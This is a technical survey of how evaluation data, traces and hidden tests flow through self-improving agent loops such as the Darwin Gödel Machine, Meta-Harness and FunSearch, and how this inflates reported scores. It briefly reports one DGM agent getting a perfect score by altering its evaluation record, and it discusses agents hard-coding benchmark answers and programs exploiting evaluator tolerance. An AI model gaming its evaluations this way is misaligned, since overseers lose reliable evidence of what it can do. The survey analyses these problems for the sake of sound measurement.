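# Evaluation logs and failure diagnostics in self-improving agent loops

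## The improvement loop and the three jobs of evaluation data

A self-improving agent loop is an automatic procedure that changes an AI agent, tests the changed agent on a set of benchmark tasks, and uses the results to decide what to change next. The agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, looking at the output and trying again. The loops covered here rewrite the *harness*, which is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control code that decides when to call the model and when to stop. They don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses. Until recently, human engineers did most of the tuning, largely by reading through failed runs, but in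 these loops a language model does that reading.

Benchmark results then serve as both the source of ideas for improvement and the evidence that the loop works. This double use is much of the reason published gains are difficult to interpret.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that a billing program files some invoices under the wrong month. The agent opens the code that reads dates, changes a line, says it has finished and stops. The benchmark's tests fail because the program writes dates day first and the agent assumed month first. The project's own test suite would have caught the mistake, but the agent never ran it.

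The *solver* (executor in some papers) is the agent that attempts the tasks. Each attempt produces a *trace*, a step-by-step record of model outputs, tool calls, errors and test results. An *editor* (also called a proposer, optimizer, reflector or meta agent) reads this trace, usually along with many others, and writes a change to the solver's harness. In this case it adds an instruction to run the project's test suite before finishing. The loop then runs the changed solver on 60 tasks. The old version solved 12 of them and the new one solves 15, so the loop keeps the change. If the new version had solved 11, the loop would have dropped the change and asked the editor for another.

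*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides this cycle into four stages: diagnose, propose, validate, and deploy. Systems implement these stages differently. The editor may be a separate, stronger model or, as in Self-Harness, the solver's own model in a different role. Some loops carry forward only the current best version. Others keep an *archive* of earlier versions from which later rounds can branch, so that a version with a mediocre score but one good idea remains available. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps such an archive.

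*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) formalizes the generic loop. The score S(H) of a harness H is its average reward over a set of search tasks. In each round, the editor uses the stored history of harnesses, traces and scores to write several candidates, and the loop scores them and adds the results to the history. At the end, the loop returns the harness with the highest S(H) of all those it evaluated. Some versions add a separate validation set, which can block an edit or choose the final harness.

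### Diagnostic, selection and reporting data

Tasks can do three jobs in such a loop. *Diagnostic data* are the tasks whose traces or results the editor reads to propose changes. *Selection data* are the tasks whose scores decide which candidate the loop keeps, breeds from or deploys. *Reporting data* are used only to measure the final agent, after all proposing and selecting is over.

One task can do more than one of these jobs. The invoice task was diagnostic when the editor read its trace. If it was also among the 60 tasks on which the loop compared the two versions, it was selection data, and the new solver's score included its pass on the task whose failure had prompted the change. If the developers then publish the winner's score on those 60 tasks, the invoice task does all three jobs. In a cleaner design, the editor would read traces from 40 tasks, the loop would compare candidates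 on 60 others, and the developers would score the final agent once on 100 more that had no influence on the search. That takes 200 tasks, and agent benchmarks are often smaller. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, has 89, and Zhang and colleagues used 64 of them.

The three jobs roughly match the training, validation and test sets of ordinary machine learning, but papers on agent loops do not use those words consistently. They are least consistent with "held-out". For Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a task is held out only if nobody used it to select changes, checkpoints or settings. In Zhang and colleagues' Self-Harness, a held-out task is one whose trace the editor never reads. The loop still uses these tasks to select edits, accepting an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one of the visible and held-out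 splits and falls on neither. The paper then reports the held-out pass rates as results, such as a rise from 40.5% to 61.9% for the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the same tasks serve as both selection and reporting data. Much of the rise may be real, but the loop had already rejected every edit that lowered the number of held-out passes.

The word "validation" is used just as inconsistently. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, study agents that answer questions about videos. In their baseline loop, the editor reads the validation questions directly, and the loop also uses them for selection. In GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites prompts after reflecting on failures, the editor learns from a training set, and the validation set is used only to pick the winner. GEPA's published accuracies come from separate test sets, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's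 Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Shah and Kathrotia use both terms, calling the data behind their acceptance gate a "held-out validation split". A dataset's label is therefore a poor guide to its role, which depends on whether the editor read anything from it and whether the loop used its scores to decide anything.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 54 evaluated on a clean set of tasks, meaning tasks unused for any selection, 14 also selected on their evaluation tasks, and 8 did not specify how their evaluation and selection tasks were related. The count of 54 may be too high, since an AI assistant did much of the coding. In the randomly drawn studies that a human also coded, the share with a clean set was 45% rather than 60%.

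### Selection bias

The *generalization gap* of an agent is its score on the data used in the search minus its score on unseen tasks. Some of any single gap is an accident of the split. One hand-written video harness in the study by Lin and colleagues scored 60.4% on the validation questions and 61.6% on the test questions, a gap of −1.2 points with no search at all. A search, however, tends to push the gap upward, and it does so by two separate routes. Lin and colleagues separate them by writing the validation score of a harness as a sum:

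V(H) = μ(H) + S(H) + e(H)

μ(H) is the accuracy the harness would reach on new questions. S(H) now stands for the gain from fit that helps only on the validation questions, not for the score. e(H) is noise from the harness's luck on this particular set of questions, and it averages zero for a harness picked at random.

A search selects the harness with the highest observed score. When many candidates have noisy scores, the highest score tends to be too high because the winner was partly lucky. This upward error is called *selection bias*, and it occurs even if the traces are never read.

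If 80 versions of the coding agent each have a true accuracy of 20% and are each scored on 60 tasks, the standard deviation of one score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points, so a score of 15% or 25% is unremarkable. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution as about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. For n = 80 this is 2.42 standard deviations, or about 12.5 points (2.42 × 5.16). If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version should therefore score around 32%, solving 19 or 20 tasks instead of the 12 expected from its true accuracy. On new tasks, its expected score would be 20%.

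The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 8 points for 10 candidates to about 17 for 1,000. Adding tasks reduces it faster than testing fewer candidates does. With 240 tasks instead of 60, the best of 80 candidates would appear about 6 points better than it is.

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole loop in which no proposal is better than the starting agent. With independent, normally distributed errors, the expected gain in the loop's own records is the noise's standard deviation times the expected maximum, as above, while the expected gain on an unbiased outside test is zero. The records would look like steady progress, because out of 99 useless proposals such a loop accepts 4.2 on average, each with a higher score than the last.

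In the situation just described, selection bias in a real loop should be less than 12 points, because all the candidates face the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise in a benchmark score into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question on different attempts, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Selection bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between candidates. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, all 80 scores will be too high, but no version gains an advantage over the others, so picking the best of 80 does not add to that error.

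The size of that part depends on how similar the candidates are. In Hu and Tang's loops, where language models rewrote their own instructions, each candidate's own error made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance in its measured gain, and the rest was common to all candidates in the same round. If half the variance in the invented example were common, the expected excess would drop from 12.5 points to about 9. Versions that passed and failed exactly the same tasks would have no excess, because none would be luckier than the others. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark and found that two models were right or wrong together on 85% of images on average, against the 62% expected if they erred independently. It also proved that this kind of similarity limits how far repeated use of a test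 set can mislead. Edits to a single harness probably resemble each other at least as much, though this needs checking.

The invented example is also too pessimistic because actual candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. That part can be modest when the test set is small. When Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewrites on 16 tasks, the winner's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting.

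Their main experiment nearly isolates selection bias in a working loop, because the editor took its failure examples from a separate pool and never read the selection tasks. When the loop selected on 16 tasks, the final score on those tasks still exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The experiment used small models on short classification and arithmetic questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to coding agents, but the dependence on the number of tasks matches the theory.

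The winner's lucky score also handicaps later candidates. Suppose the agent with a true accuracy of 20% leads with its lucky score of 32%, and the editor then produces a version with a true accuracy of 28%. On 60 tasks, the better version would lose the comparison roughly four times in five (again assuming independent errors). Lin and colleagues call this handicap champion inflation and estimate it at about one point in their video experiments, where the validation set had 450 questions.

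### Validation fit

*Validation fit* is the part of a score that comes from tailoring the agent to the particular selection tasks. It corresponds to S(H) in the formula and is zero for a harness whose author had no information about those tasks.

In the invoice bug example, the editor's instruction to run the project's tests before finishing could help on thousands of other projects. But because the editor had read the trace, it could just as easily have written "In billing programs, read dates day first." That line would also fix the invoice task, but on the next billing program, which may write the month first, it would do nothing or cause harm. Both edits raise the selection score by the same amount, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

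This kind of fit can arise only if information about the tasks reaches the editor. Traces provide the most, because they often contain the task's text and sometimes the expected answer. A list of which tasks passed and failed provides much less, but an editor can still use it to keep adjusting the harness until particular tasks flip. In the video experiments, the gap did widen as the editor saw more. Validation fit comes from task information that the loop passes back during the search, which makes it a different problem from benchmark contamination, where the benchmark was in the model's pretraining data. It may have been there as rephrased questions, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports in synthetic training data.

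The two errors also need different remedies. Running the winner again on the same 60 tasks removes the luck of its particular attempts but not the fit, because the day-first rule will pass the invoice task every time. Hiding the traces from the editor removes most of the opportunity for fit but doesn't reduce selection bias, because the loop still picks the highest of many noisy scores. A fresh set of tasks exposes both errors, provided the tasks don't share the quirk that the editor exploited. The set stays fresh only as long as nobody uses its scores to make decisions. If the developers see a disappointing result and switch to the runner-up, they have used their reporting data as selection data.

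## From a failed run to a code change

What the editor reads and passes on determines how much of a task can end up in the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a convenient example of one full turn of the loop, because *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes the system's prompts, its selection rule and several of its code changes. DGM starts from one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. In each of 80 iterations, it picks an agent from its archive and tries to make a better version of it.

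The tasks come from one of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the solver gets the code of a real Python project and an *issue* (a bug report or feature request), and has to write a *patch* (a set of changes to the code). Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. In both, tests determine the outcome, and the solver never sees their results.

### Choosing a parent and a failure

An iteration begins with a weighted draw from the archive. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

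w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The left-hand factor favors high scores. It is 0.05 for an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%, so with no children on either side, the 50% agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent as the 20% agent. The right-hand factor favors agents that the search has barely explored. Once the 50% agent has nine working children, the two agents have about the same chance. Only agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw.

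DGM then picks something for the parent to fix. On Polyglot, this is always a randomly drawn task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, it may instead be a goal that DGM's designers wrote in advance, according to He's analysis of the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). DGM considers three such goals in order and assigns each eligible goal with probability 0.25, stopping once it assigns one. The first, "solve empty patches", is eligible if at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch. The second, "solve stochasticity" (presumably meaning the variation between repeated attempts), is always eligible. The third, "solve context length", is eligible if the parent ran out of context on a failed task. If DGM assigns none of these goals, it draws one of the parent's unresolved tasks.

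For a parent with both problems, a failed task therefore prompts only 42% of the changes (0.75³), compared with 75% for a parent with neither. For the rest, people have already done part of the diagnosis. For example, one change behind the best SWE-bench agent makes the solver try again, up to three attempts in total, if its patch is empty or alters only test files. That fits the empty-patch goal, but a single failed task could also have led to it.

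When DGM draws a task, it picks from the same tasks that produced the parent's score. Like the invoice task, the drawn task is therefore used for both diagnosis and selection.

### What the diagnosing model reads

In the main description of DGM, each parent agent analyzes its own evaluation logs. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, OpenAI's o1 analyzed the failure instead and wrote a proposal. They chose o1 for its reasoning ability. The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned the proposal into code.

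"Evaluation log" is a loose name for what o1 receives. For a SWE-bench task, its prompt contains the running log of the attempt and several other items, including the hidden tests and their results, which neither the solver nor the parent agent sees:

| Material | Solver, during the attempt | o1, afterwards | Parent agent, while editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the issue | reads it | reads it | does not see it |
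| Running log: the model's messages, its tool calls and their output | produces it | reads it | does not see it |
| Submitted patch | writes it | reads it | does not see it |
| Hidden tests for the issue | does not see them | reads them | does not see them |
| Results of the hidden tests | does not see them | reads them | does not see them |
| The agent's own code | runs on it | reads it | reads and changes it |
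| Proposal | – | writes it | reads it |

In the invoice example, o1 could work out from the hidden tests and their results that the program writes dates day first. It could then write a rule that passes this one task.

Agents can also alter the log itself, as in one DGM experiment where an agent got a perfect score by changing the record used to evaluate it.

### From diagnosis to proposal

Zhang and colleagues instruct o1 to find one improvement to the agent's general coding ability. They tell it several times to avoid anything specific to an issue or repository, and they rule out tools with hard-coded details such as file paths. o1 answers in five fields: a summary of the log, a list of possible improvements, the one it chose, a suggestion for implementing it, and a problem description in the style of a GitHub issue. DGM passes only the implementation suggestion and the problem description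 to the parent agent. The parent's job is then much like another SWE-bench task, with its own code as the project.

The parent agent never receives the failed attempt, so it can't copy from it. The ban on task-specific proposals is weaker because it is only an instruction to o1, which has read the hidden tests, and nothing filters what o1 writes in the two fields. For example, a proposal to read dates day first in billing programs would break the instruction but still reach the parent agent unchanged.

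Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could easily score well by hard-coding solutions. They inspected logs and agent changes by hand and found no sign of this. Their inspection is reasonable evidence against copied answers, which are easy to spot in code, but weaker evidence against rules that look general and happen to suit a few of the benchmark's projects.

The hard filter also leaves the parent agent with no trace to check o1's diagnosis against. If o1 misunderstands why the solver failed, the parent agent won't notice the mistake and will build what the proposal describes.

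### Testing the child and adding it to the archive

The parent edits its own code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, producing a new agent, the child. DGM runs the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, DGM runs it on 50 more. DGM gives the strongest SWE-bench agents a longer test.

A child enters DGM's archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, which was true of 51% of the attempts on SWE-bench. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent or solve the task that prompted the change, since that task counts for no more than any other in the score. The loop in the opening example was stricter, because it dropped any version that solved fewer tasks than the current one. DGM leaves most of the selection to the next weighted draw, where a child with a poor score still has a small chance of becoming a parent. The line of descent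 that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent.

### One change, traced back

The original editing tool could only show or overwrite an entire file. To change one line, the model had to rewrite the whole file, and a mistake elsewhere could break working code.

One of o1's proposals was to drop the overwrite command and add one called "str_replace", which takes a piece of existing text and its replacement. The command should write nothing unless the existing text occurs exactly once in the file. The stated aim was small edits "with minimal breakage". The parent agent implemented the proposal almost exactly. Its new function counts the occurrences of the old text and returns an error unless there is exactly one. The agent also wrote tests for the new command, including one for text that occurs several times. The child, number 24 in the archive,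 scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from it.

Another proposal addressed the same weakness with edits by line number or by word and a check that the surrounding code stayed intact. The resulting agent, number 6, scored 23.3%. (The paper seems to print these two proposals under each other's numbers; the pairing here follows the code.) Zhang and colleagues present the two agents as a case where implementation details made a large difference. But the comparison is confounded by different starting points, since the code shows that agent 24's parent could already view a selected range of lines, while agent 6 started from the original tool.

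It is harder to trace the change back to a particular failure. Neither proposal mentions a project, an issue or a test, and Zhang and colleagues print both without the failures that prompted them. In the public logs, He found that three failures early in the SWE-bench run, from two projects and two parents, had all led o1 to suggest letting the tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Agent 6's proposal fits that description.

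o1 may not have needed the failures for this. The original tool's description, which was part of the code in its prompt, states outright that the tool doesn't support partial edits. A diagnosis can be right about the agent and owe little to the failed run. As far as task content goes, the filters worked here, since nothing in either change refers to the task that prompted it.

### Browsing the full history

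DGM shows its diagnosing model one attempt by one agent. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Harness* that such narrow or compressed feedback loses too much information, because a decision about what to store or retrieve may cause trouble only many steps later. Their editor is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.6. It has access to a folder for every harness the search has tried, containing the source code, scores and traces, which include prompts, tool calls, model outputs and state changes. The editor searches these folders with ordinary terminal commands and decides what to open and which earlier harness to build on.

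The editor produces a complete new harness, usually a single Python file. A quick check confirms that the harness runs, a separate program evaluates it, and the results go into a new folder. In a run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the editor opened a median of 82 files per iteration, of which 41% were source code and 40% were traces.

In the same run, a long history let the editor compare earlier candidates and work out why they had failed. Its first two candidates each combined bug fixes with a rewritten prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%, against 64.4% for the starting harness. Both used the new prompt, which included an instruction to clean up, and the editor concluded that solvers were deleting things they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%. After three more unsuccessful attempts, the editor stopped changing the solver's control code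 and prompt wording and added a step that lists the installed languages, package managers and files before the model's first turn. This produced the best harness of the run.

DGM's o1 could not have compared candidates this way. However, the editor's explanation is based on differences of five to seven points, which could partly be chance on a benchmark of this size.

The history also contains far more task content than a DGM proposal does. The same editor diagnoses failures and implements changes, so it can write anything it reads in a trace into the harness. In its recorded reasoning, the editor names one task, "configure-git-webserver", describes how solvers got stuck on it, and cites a result from a separate, earlier search.

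Lee and colleagues hide test-set results from the editor, but for Terminal-Bench they used the same 89 tasks for search and evaluation. They therefore checked the evolved harnesses for task-specific text, both by hand and with automatic pattern searches. Pattern searches can find a task's name or a copied file path, but would probably miss a rule such as "read dates day first", which contains no text from the task.

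### Comparing traces

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different limitation, that a single failed trace doesn't show whether the agent has a general weakness or the task was just odd. Its system, MGM, also keeps an archive of coding agents, but it usually gives the editor two traces to compare.

When the archive has enough material, 45% of edits use two traces of the same agent on different tasks, at least one of them a failure. The editor looks for a pattern that recurs or differs between them and makes a general change. Another 45% use traces of two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task. If one of the agents solved it, MGM edits the one that failed and uses the successful trace as a reference. If both failed, it edits the one from the branch with the better record. The remaining 10% use a single failed trace, as DGM does. Every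 edit changes one agent's own code, and MGM never copies source files between agents.

Liu and colleagues support the comparison of failures with a simple model. Suppose an agent has L separate capabilities, each task requires k of them, and a failure means that at least one of the k is defective. A single failed task then leaves k suspects. If two failures have the same cause, the cause must lie among the capabilities that both tasks require, and the expected number of these is

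1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1)

With the values Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, L = 100 and k = 5, the number of suspects falls from 5 to about 1.2. They note that the argument depends on the failures sharing a cause. If the invoice task failed because of a date format and another task failed because of a missing library, comparing them would only encourage the editor to find a pattern that isn't there.

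Liu and colleagues' experiments give some support to the full method but don't settle which kind of comparison helps. On a Polyglot subset of 60 tasks, MGM's selected agent reached 93.2%, against 77.9% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a relative of DGM that uses only single failures. When they removed the comparisons between branches but kept those within one agent, the score fell to 74.6%, slightly worse than with single failures alone. They note that they could do only a small number of independent runs, so a gap of a few points may be noise.

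MGM closes one route to task content that DGM leaves open. Liu and colleagues give their agents no private tests or test results during the search. (Each trace is marked pass or fail, so "test results" must mean the detailed output.) But a successful reference trace can reveal as much as the hidden tests would, since it normally includes the code that passed.

In one case, agents in one branch of the archive had learned to treat a task's tests as an exact specification of function names, values and error messages. This branch had solved a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. MGM used a successful trace from it to edit a failing agent from another branch, and the child solved the exercise too. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the transfer of a general skill. Because the trace gave the editor a working solution to the same exercise, success on other tasks is better evidence for their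 interpretation than success on this one.

### Written summaries

In many prompt optimizers, a language model reads the trace of an attempt and writes a short summary of what went wrong, and the editor works from that summary. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA's feedback comes to about 8,000 tokens per candidate, compared with up to 10 million in Meta-Harness. DGM's proposal is also a summary, but it describes a remedy and leaves out the failure.

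A summary removes most of a task's raw text, but its length is a poor guide to how much it reveals. "The program writes dates day first" is enough to solve the invoice task, while thousands of lines of terminal output may contain nothing useful. How much a summary reveals depends on what the summarizing model was given and what its instructions allow it to repeat.

Summaries can also lose information the editor needs. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of their search on text classification. When the editor had only earlier code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and the best 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model gave 34.9% and 38.7%, no real improvement. With code, scores and full traces, the figures were 50.0% and 56.7%. However, these accuracies were measured on the search tasks, and only the full version let the editor read raw traces from those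 tasks, so part of its lead may come from fitting to them.

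## What evolutionary program search passes back to the model

Evolutionary program search runs a similar loop on ordinary programs, such as a function that decides which box an item should go into. A language model writes variants of a program, an *evaluator* (user-supplied code) runs and scores each one, and the better variants become material for further variants. Most of these programs never call a language model, so they leave no agent trace. The model writing the variants receives only the information about earlier attempts that the evaluator and the prompt template pass on. In some systems this is the ranking of two programs, and in others it includes full error logs.

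### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, gives the model the sparsest feedback. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user writes an evaluator and a program skeleton, and FunSearch rewrites one function inside the skeleton. In box packing, the skeleton puts each item into the box with the highest priority, and the model writes only the function that calculates the priority.

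At each step, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from its database, favoring high scores and short code. It puts them in the prompt in order of increasing score, with names ending in v0 and v1, then adds the header of an empty v2 function for the model to complete. The evaluator runs the new version on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output, and stores the rest.

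FunSearch divides its database into ten separate populations, or *islands*, so that one early success can't crowd out every other idea. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The pseudocode for FunSearch, in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, puts no scores or error messages into the prompt. The model can tell from the version numbers which of two programs did better, but it never sees a failed program. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from the model to get its results.

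### AlphaEvolve and the open frameworks

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is FunSearch's successor. It can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Richer prompts are one likely reason, but AlphaEvolve also uses much stronger models.

AlphaEvolve's prompt shows the model several earlier programs with named scores. In one example, an image classifier has an accuracy of 0.862, a log-loss measure of 0.387 and an average of the two, 0.624. The prompt can also contain the output of running a program, background material such as equations or papers, and instructions written earlier by a language model. The model answers with search-and-replace edits. For qualities that are hard to calculate, such as simplicity, a separate model can grade each program. AlphaEvolve adds the grade to the other scores or uses it to discard the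 program, so this feedback is a number rather than a written critique.

Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product for its cloud customers (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). The commercial version passes back more text. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator returns an overall score, a breakdown into sub-scores and penalties, and "textual insights" (raw logs and failure details that go into later prompts). In the introductory exercises of Google's *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, candidate programs run on the user's own machine and a script there sends back the results, so a user who wanted to protect the test instances could leave the logs out.

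OpenEvolve, an open-source framework of the same type, has an "artifact side-channel" that carries error messages and other debugging output into later prompts. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from Sakana AI that stores a fitness score, text feedback and a set of "public metrics" for each program. The prompt for modifying a program includes its public metrics and text feedback. The word "public" suggests that an evaluator can also calculate metrics that the model doesn't see. ShinkaEvolve chooses parents by nearly the same formula as DGM, but measures each score against the population's median instead of 0.5.

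Of these systems, ShinkaEvolve comes closest to giving the model a written critique. At regular intervals (every ten generations in one run), another model summarizes the recent programs and writes up to five recommendations, which ShinkaEvolve adds to later prompts. These recommendations can spread a lesson from one program to the whole population, even if the lesson holds only for the test instances.

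There is little evidence on how much the extra feedback helps. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without background material and without evolution, but did not test removing only the returned results. Dria's *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents* tests the effect of the debugging output separately. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical code, OpenEvolve scored 1.29x with this output and 1.07x without it. However, changing only the temperature, a setting for the randomness of the model's answers, moved the score between 1.02x and 1.29x, so one comparison of this size isn't strong evidence. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets, but comparisons between whole frameworks don't isolate the effect of feedback because the frameworks differ in many other ways.

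### Staged evaluation

A full evaluation can take a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours feasible for a single AlphaEvolve candidate. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an *evaluation cascade*, in which the user orders the tests from easy to hard and a program moves on only if its results so far are promising. Similarly, DGM runs a child on 10 tasks before the next 50.

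In a cascade with three stages, a program can fail at any stage or pass them all, so pass/fail results alone distinguish at most four outcomes. The model gets far more information if the evaluator also returns the log of the test that stopped the program. The first stage deserves the most care because every candidate runs it, so a search that overfits to particular tests will probably overfit most to the tests in that stage.

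A cascade can also inflate scores without revealing anything to the model. Suppose versions of a coding agent with a true accuracy of 20% must solve at least 3 of 10 tasks to continue. If successes are independent, about a third of the versions pass, and those versions solve an average of 3.5 tasks instead of 2. If the 10 tasks also count toward a final score on 60 tasks, the versions that pass will average 22.5%, even before the best one is selected. Excluding these 10 tasks from the final score removes this error.

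### Exact evaluators

Many of the problems in these papers have *exact* evaluators, which check the object the user wants, so neither leaked test content nor lucky scores can do any harm. A *sampled* evaluator instead runs a program on some instances of a problem and averages the results to estimate how the program will do on others.

FunSearch's best-known result relied on an exact evaluator. A *cap set* is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, where sums wrap around so that 3 counts as 0. With two entries per vector, the set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) qualifies. The aim is to find the largest such set for a given number of entries. FunSearch evolved a function that gives every possible vector a priority. The skeleton goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. With eight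 entries, this produced a set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known.

A computer can check the set exactly by taking each of its 130,816 pairs, calculating the only vector that would bring the sum to zero, and confirming that this vector isn't in the set. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size. Reporting the best of 140 runs on an agent benchmark would require a large correction, but the exact check makes that unnecessary here, and the other 136 runs only added to the compute used. The function also doesn't need to generalize. The set of 512 would be just as valid if the function contained constants that were useless for vectors with nine entries.

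AlphaEvolve's matrix result is similar, although its evaluator involved some randomness. The evolved program was a search algorithm. Novikov and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and scored it by the best result it reached and how often it reached it, so luck could inflate its score. But they wanted the program's output, a recipe for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. They rounded the recipe's entries to whole or half numbers so that they could verify it without numerical error.

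However, an evaluator meant to be exact can inflate scores if it tolerates even small errors. In *ShinkaEvolve*, the task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. The evaluator in the main run tolerated errors of up to one millionth, which a program could use to get a slightly larger sum. Lange and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking every radius by 0.00000001 and checking the result with AlphaEvolve's strict evaluator. The sum fell from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284, a loss hundreds of times smaller than the lead over AlphaEvolve's 2.6358.

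The user may also have formalized the wrong problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions. More data won't fix this, because the program has done exactly what the evaluator rewards.

### Sampled evaluators

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a fixed-capacity bin without information about later items. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Under a standard rule, *best fit*, each item goes into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from this rule and tried to improve it.

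In the first set of instances, bins hold 150 units and items measure between 20 and 100. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 68 units free and another has 100. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 18, which is too small for any later item. The rules FunSearch found usually use a bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise use one that will have more room left. They would probably put this item in the second bin.

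The better rule suits items that are never smaller than 20. The prompt did not list any items, so the search found this rule through scores alone. Over a million samples, the order of two programs and the survival of the better ones can carry a lot of information about the data. That information was useful here because future items would come from the same range, but the same process could have fitted the rule to accidents of the training instances, such as a run of large items at the start.

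Romera-Paredes and colleagues guarded against this by using three separate sets of instances, described in the supplement. FunSearch evolved the rules on 20 generated instances of 120 items each. The researchers used another 20 instances, of 250 items each, to choose which rules to keep at the end. The results came from OR1 to OR4, four public datasets not used in the search. A second experiment drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads, and used 5,000 items per instance for both training and validation.

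The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical lower bound.

| Test set | Items per instance | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch's rules won on every fresh set, which would be unlikely if they had mainly fitted the training instances. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also note that the lead grows with instance size, although training used only the smallest size. That is a little generous for OR2, whose instances were the same size as the validation instances. The percentage in the Weibull rows falls mostly because the waste is spread over more bins. It drops about as fast as the number of items rises, so the number of wasted bins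 stays nearly constant, which means the rule holds up on large instances but doesn't get better at packing them.

Results appear to vary only modestly between runs. Ten separate runs on the Weibull problem gave an average excess of 0.44% ± 0.11% on the instances with 10,000 items, and all ten beat best fit. If ± stands for a standard deviation, the 0.32% in the table is about one standard deviation better than that average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't explain how they chose the run behind this figure in either the published results or the description of the datasets.

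The published results also leave out the scores on the training and validation instances, so readers cannot calculate the generalization gap. They do not include a test of the OR rule on Weibull items or of the Weibull rule on OR items. The fresh instances come from the same kind of source, so testing on them would not reveal a rule that fails when items of size 10 start to arrive.

### Later workloads and unseen problems

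GEPA's documentation describes AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as limited to a single task, without a mode for generalizing to unseen examples. That may be a fair description of their interfaces, but users can split the data themselves, as the AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve teams did.

AlphaEvolve's best-documented case is the assignment of computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors can't accept more jobs, and its processors sit idle. For each job and machine, let c and m be the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. AlphaEvolve found the score

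−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

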